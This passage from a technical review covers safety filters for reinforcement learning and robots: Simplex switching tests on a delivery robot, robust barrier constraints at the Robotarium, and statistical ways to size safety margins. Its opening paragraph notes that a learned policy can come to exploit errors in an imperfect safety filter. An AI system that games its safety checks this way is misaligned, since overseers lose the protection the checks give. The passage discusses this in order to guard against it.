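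A policy is more likely to exploit an imperfect safety filter if its task reward doesn't penalize violations. Zhang and colleagues train FAITH's policy without such a penalty. Differentiable safety layers carry the same risk, but the policy needs less searching to find an exploitable error because the projection already places unsafe proposals on the constraint limit.

New data can correct such errors if training keeps returning to them. FAITH's safety critic keeps training on old unsafe and near-boundary transitions so that it doesn't forget them as the policy improves. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a dynamics model to the data and trains a filter inside that model until the filter passes an evaluation. It then trains the policy with the filter in place, collects new data from the environment and repeats the cycle. This can reveal errors that the policy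 has learned to exploit, but only after the policy has visited the states where they occur.

### Switching under injected faults

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested an explicit Simplex filter on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The filter checked a proposed command every 0.05 seconds. Its precomputed region contained the position and heading errors from which a fallback controller could return the robot to the path without straying more than 1 m from it.

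Because the region depends on how sharply the path bends, the researchers computed a separate one for each range of curvature. The checker intersects only the regions that apply to the coming stretch of path, so it accepts more commands than it would with a single region that had to work on every bend. The robot had a fast fallback controller and a slower one that could recover from more states. It could use either or switch between them during a recovery.

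To force interventions, Jäger and colleagues reversed the primary controller's steering. The table shows the largest distance from the path in metres across their tests with circular paths, along with the result for the original equations:

| Steps predicted | Original equations | Gazebo simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 5 | not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 10 | not tested | 0.81 | 1.11 |
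| 15 | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The one-step checker worked in all 4,000 simulated runs on random paths when the simulation used the same equations as the region computation. It failed in Gazebo, which added wheel slip and sensor noise, and in every setup on the real robot. The proof described a robot that responded differently from the ones in these later tests.

In Gazebo simulations, predicting 10 steps ahead seemed sufficient. On the real robot, 10 steps worked with either fallback alone, but when the robot could switch between the two, it broke the limit on two of the three circular paths. Only 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot safe in all nine setups.

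A longer prediction works here because the calculation applies the faulty command for more steps, so the predicted state leaves the region sooner and the checker switches earlier. The horizon is in effect a safety margin that the researchers tuned by experiment, and the original proof doesn't show that 15 steps are enough. The 15-step tests included 70 interventions without a violation. If the interventions were independent, that result would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 4%. The researchers suggest adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the offline analysis, so that a proof can replace the tuning.

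The injected fault affected only the primary controller, so the tests show how wheel slip and delay can disrupt a recovery, but not what happens if the fallback's own steering fails.

False rejections came instead from the checker's estimate of the path's curvature, which it computes from nearby waypoints. Using a short stretch of waypoints captures sharp bends but makes the estimate sensitive to noise, which triggers unnecessary interventions. A longer stretch smooths out the noise but can underestimate a bend and lead the checker to accept an unsafe command. On the real robot, one sudden change in curvature after the software replanned the path triggered the fallback for one time step.

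To prevent frequent switching, the robot returned control only after it was well inside a smaller region around the path. Changing the required margin had no systematic effect in Gazebo, probably because this smaller region lay far from the boundary at which the fallback took over. Jäger and colleagues point out that optimization-based filters can also chatter when small fluctuations near a boundary repeatedly activate and release a constraint.

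The checker was also used with a neural network that had learned to drive from human demonstrations. With 12 predicted steps, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of an urban path in three runs, excluding the start and finish. It needed only about one brief intervention per run, so this is a much milder test than reversed steering.

### Robust barrier constraints

A robust barrier constraint puts the margin into the optimization problem. Suppose the state's real rate of change equals the model's prediction plus an unknown disturbance d from a known set D. The disturbance adds ∇bᵀd to the rate of change of b, where ∇b is the vector of derivatives of b with respect to the state. To allow for the worst disturbance, the safeguard requires

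predicted rate of change of b ≥ −p·b − (smallest value of ∇bᵀd for d in D).

If D is the smallest convex set containing a finite list of vectors, ∇bᵀd reaches its minimum over D at one of those vectors because it is linear in d, so the safeguard only has to check the list. For example, when p = 1, a robot 0.5 m from an obstacle may approach it at up to 0.5 m/s. If wheel slip can add up to 0.1 m/s toward the obstacle, the limit on the robot's commanded speed drops to 0.4 m/s.

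Worn brakes need a different version of the safeguard because their error scales the action. The worst case then depends on the action the solver chooses, so the safeguard can't subtract a fixed amount. In *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*, Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) instead write one linear constraint for each extreme case. For a wheeled robot with three state components and two action components, a direct approach would need 64 constraints. They reduce this to four by first combining the uncertainty in all state components into its effect on b.

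The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers remotely run experiments on small robots, was one reason to develop robust barrier functions. According to *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019), ordinary barrier functions had protected thousands of experiments there, but lost data packets and wheel slip still kept the laboratory from running without human supervision.

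In a later test at the Robotarium, Emam and colleagues had seven robots repeatedly cross a circle to the opposite side, which brought them all close to each other near the centre. Each filter ran for 30 minutes. The robots collided repeatedly with the ordinary barrier filter, first after five crossings, but never with the robust one. They completed 42 crossings with the robust filter and 82 with the ordinary one. Three unusually slow crossings, probably due to network delays, account for part of that gap.

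This is good hardware evidence that unmodelled effects can defeat an ordinary barrier filter, and that protecting against them can halve the work the robots complete. However, the model assumes the robots can stop immediately, so zero speed always satisfies the constraints. That solution is not guaranteed for a vehicle with momentum, which takes time to stop.

Emam and colleagues also built robust constraints into a differentiable safety layer and trained policies through it with SAC. Their simulations included a wheeled robot on a slope and a line of cars, some of which accelerated 10% more than the model predicted. They observed no safety violations during training. Passing gradients through the layer made little difference for the wheeled robot, which had round obstacles to avoid. It made learning much faster for the cars, where the layer could brake or accelerate abruptly.

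The constraints can also differ between training and use, a mismatch that a robust margin for disturbances doesn't address. In one test with obstacles in new positions, a wheeled robot trained through the layer reached its goal in only 17% of 200 layouts. Its critic had learned low values around the old obstacles, so the policy kept avoiding places that were now free. A second version left the safeguard's next correction out of the calculation of future value but still corrected every action during training. It reached the goal in 63% of layouts, compared with 81% for a policy trained without obstacles or a safeguard.

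### Choosing the size of the margin

A robust constraint is only as good as its disturbance set. Each way of choosing that set, or the resulting margin, rests on a different assumption:

| Source of the margin | Assumption behind the guarantee |
|---|---|
| A fixed set of disturbances | The real disturbance never leaves the set |
| A box around recorded errors | Later errors resemble the recorded ones |
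| A Gaussian process | The statistical model describes the error correctly |
| A disturbance observer | The disturbance changes slowly enough to track |
| Conformal prediction | New runs resemble the calibration runs |
| A sequential test | A safe starting margin exists, and the risk rises only by a bounded amount |

The simplest data-driven approach is to record how much the real motion differs from the prediction and draw a convex set around the errors. Emam and colleagues used a box that contained more than 99% of the errors. That may not be enough for a filter running 100 times a second. If 1% of errors fell outside the box, independently of each other, there would be one every second on average. Many of these would do no harm, because the robot would be far from an obstacle or the error would push it away from one.

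A Gaussian process can make the disturbance set depend on the state. This statistical model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for an unknown quantity, with less uncertainty near past data. For each component of the disturbance, the safeguard uses the interval from μ − kσ to μ + kσ. With k = 2, the interval contains about 95.5% of values if the statistical model is right. Three independent components all lie within their intervals only about 87% of the time.

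In a test of this method on real robots, commands were weakened by 20% in one quarter of the Robotarium's arena. The robots began with a large assumed disturbance and updated the model after every 50 data points. They learned the weaker response in that quarter without any collisions. The method assumes that the disturbance doesn't change over time, so it suits a permanently slippery patch of floor better than brakes that keep wearing out.

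A disturbance observer estimates the model's current error by comparing the measured motion with the model's prediction, then feeds the estimate into the barrier constraint. In *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Cheng reports fewer violations and less computation than with a Gaussian-process method on a simulated wheeled robot and quadrotor. *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (2024) combines an observer with a learned correction to the model and adds a test on a small physical race car (F1/10). An observer always lags slightly behind a sudden change, such as a car reaching ice, so a safety guarantee requires a limit on how fast the disturbance can change.

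### Calibrating the margin

Conformal prediction sets a margin from past errors without assuming a particular probability distribution. With 99 calibration runs, for example, a margin equal to the 95th smallest error will cover the error in a new run with probability at least 95%, provided the new run comes from the same distribution. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies this to a checker by calibrating the threshold for switching to a learned fallback according to how safely that fallback actually performs.

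The assumption is awkward for a safeguard. A smaller margin lets the system enter different states, where the errors may be larger than those in the calibration runs. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, therefore collect evidence while the filter runs. Their filter requires

predicted b at the next step − c ≥ q·b now,

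where c is the margin and q is between 0 and 1. If the real b falls short of its prediction by no more than c, it remains zero or positive.

The method starts with a large margin and tests several smaller candidates in parallel. In one example, Trakas and colleagues want the error to have less than a 10% chance of exceeding a candidate margin at each step. The evidence for that candidate starts at 1. After each step, the method multiplies it by 1.05 if the error stayed within the margin and by 0.55 if it didn't. When the evidence reaches 20, the method certifies the candidate. Without any failures, this takes 62 steps, and each failure cancels about 12 successes.

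If the true chance of exceeding the margin were 10% or more on every step, the expected multiplier would be at most 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. The evidence would then not grow on average, and it would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The 5% bound holds even though the method checks the evidence at every step and the filter affects the data.

A 10% risk per step is far too high for most machines. With the same threshold of 20, certifying a risk of 0.1% would take about 3,000 consecutive successes, or five minutes at ten decisions per second. The certificate also covers only past risk, so the filter needs a bound on how much the risk can rise afterwards.

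Trakas and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots in corridors and mazes. The method needs a starting margin large enough to cover every possible error but small enough that the filter always has an allowed action. For the vehicle, an engineer would already have to know a level of braking that the worn brakes can always deliver. The engineer could then use the data to check whether a smaller margin is safe.
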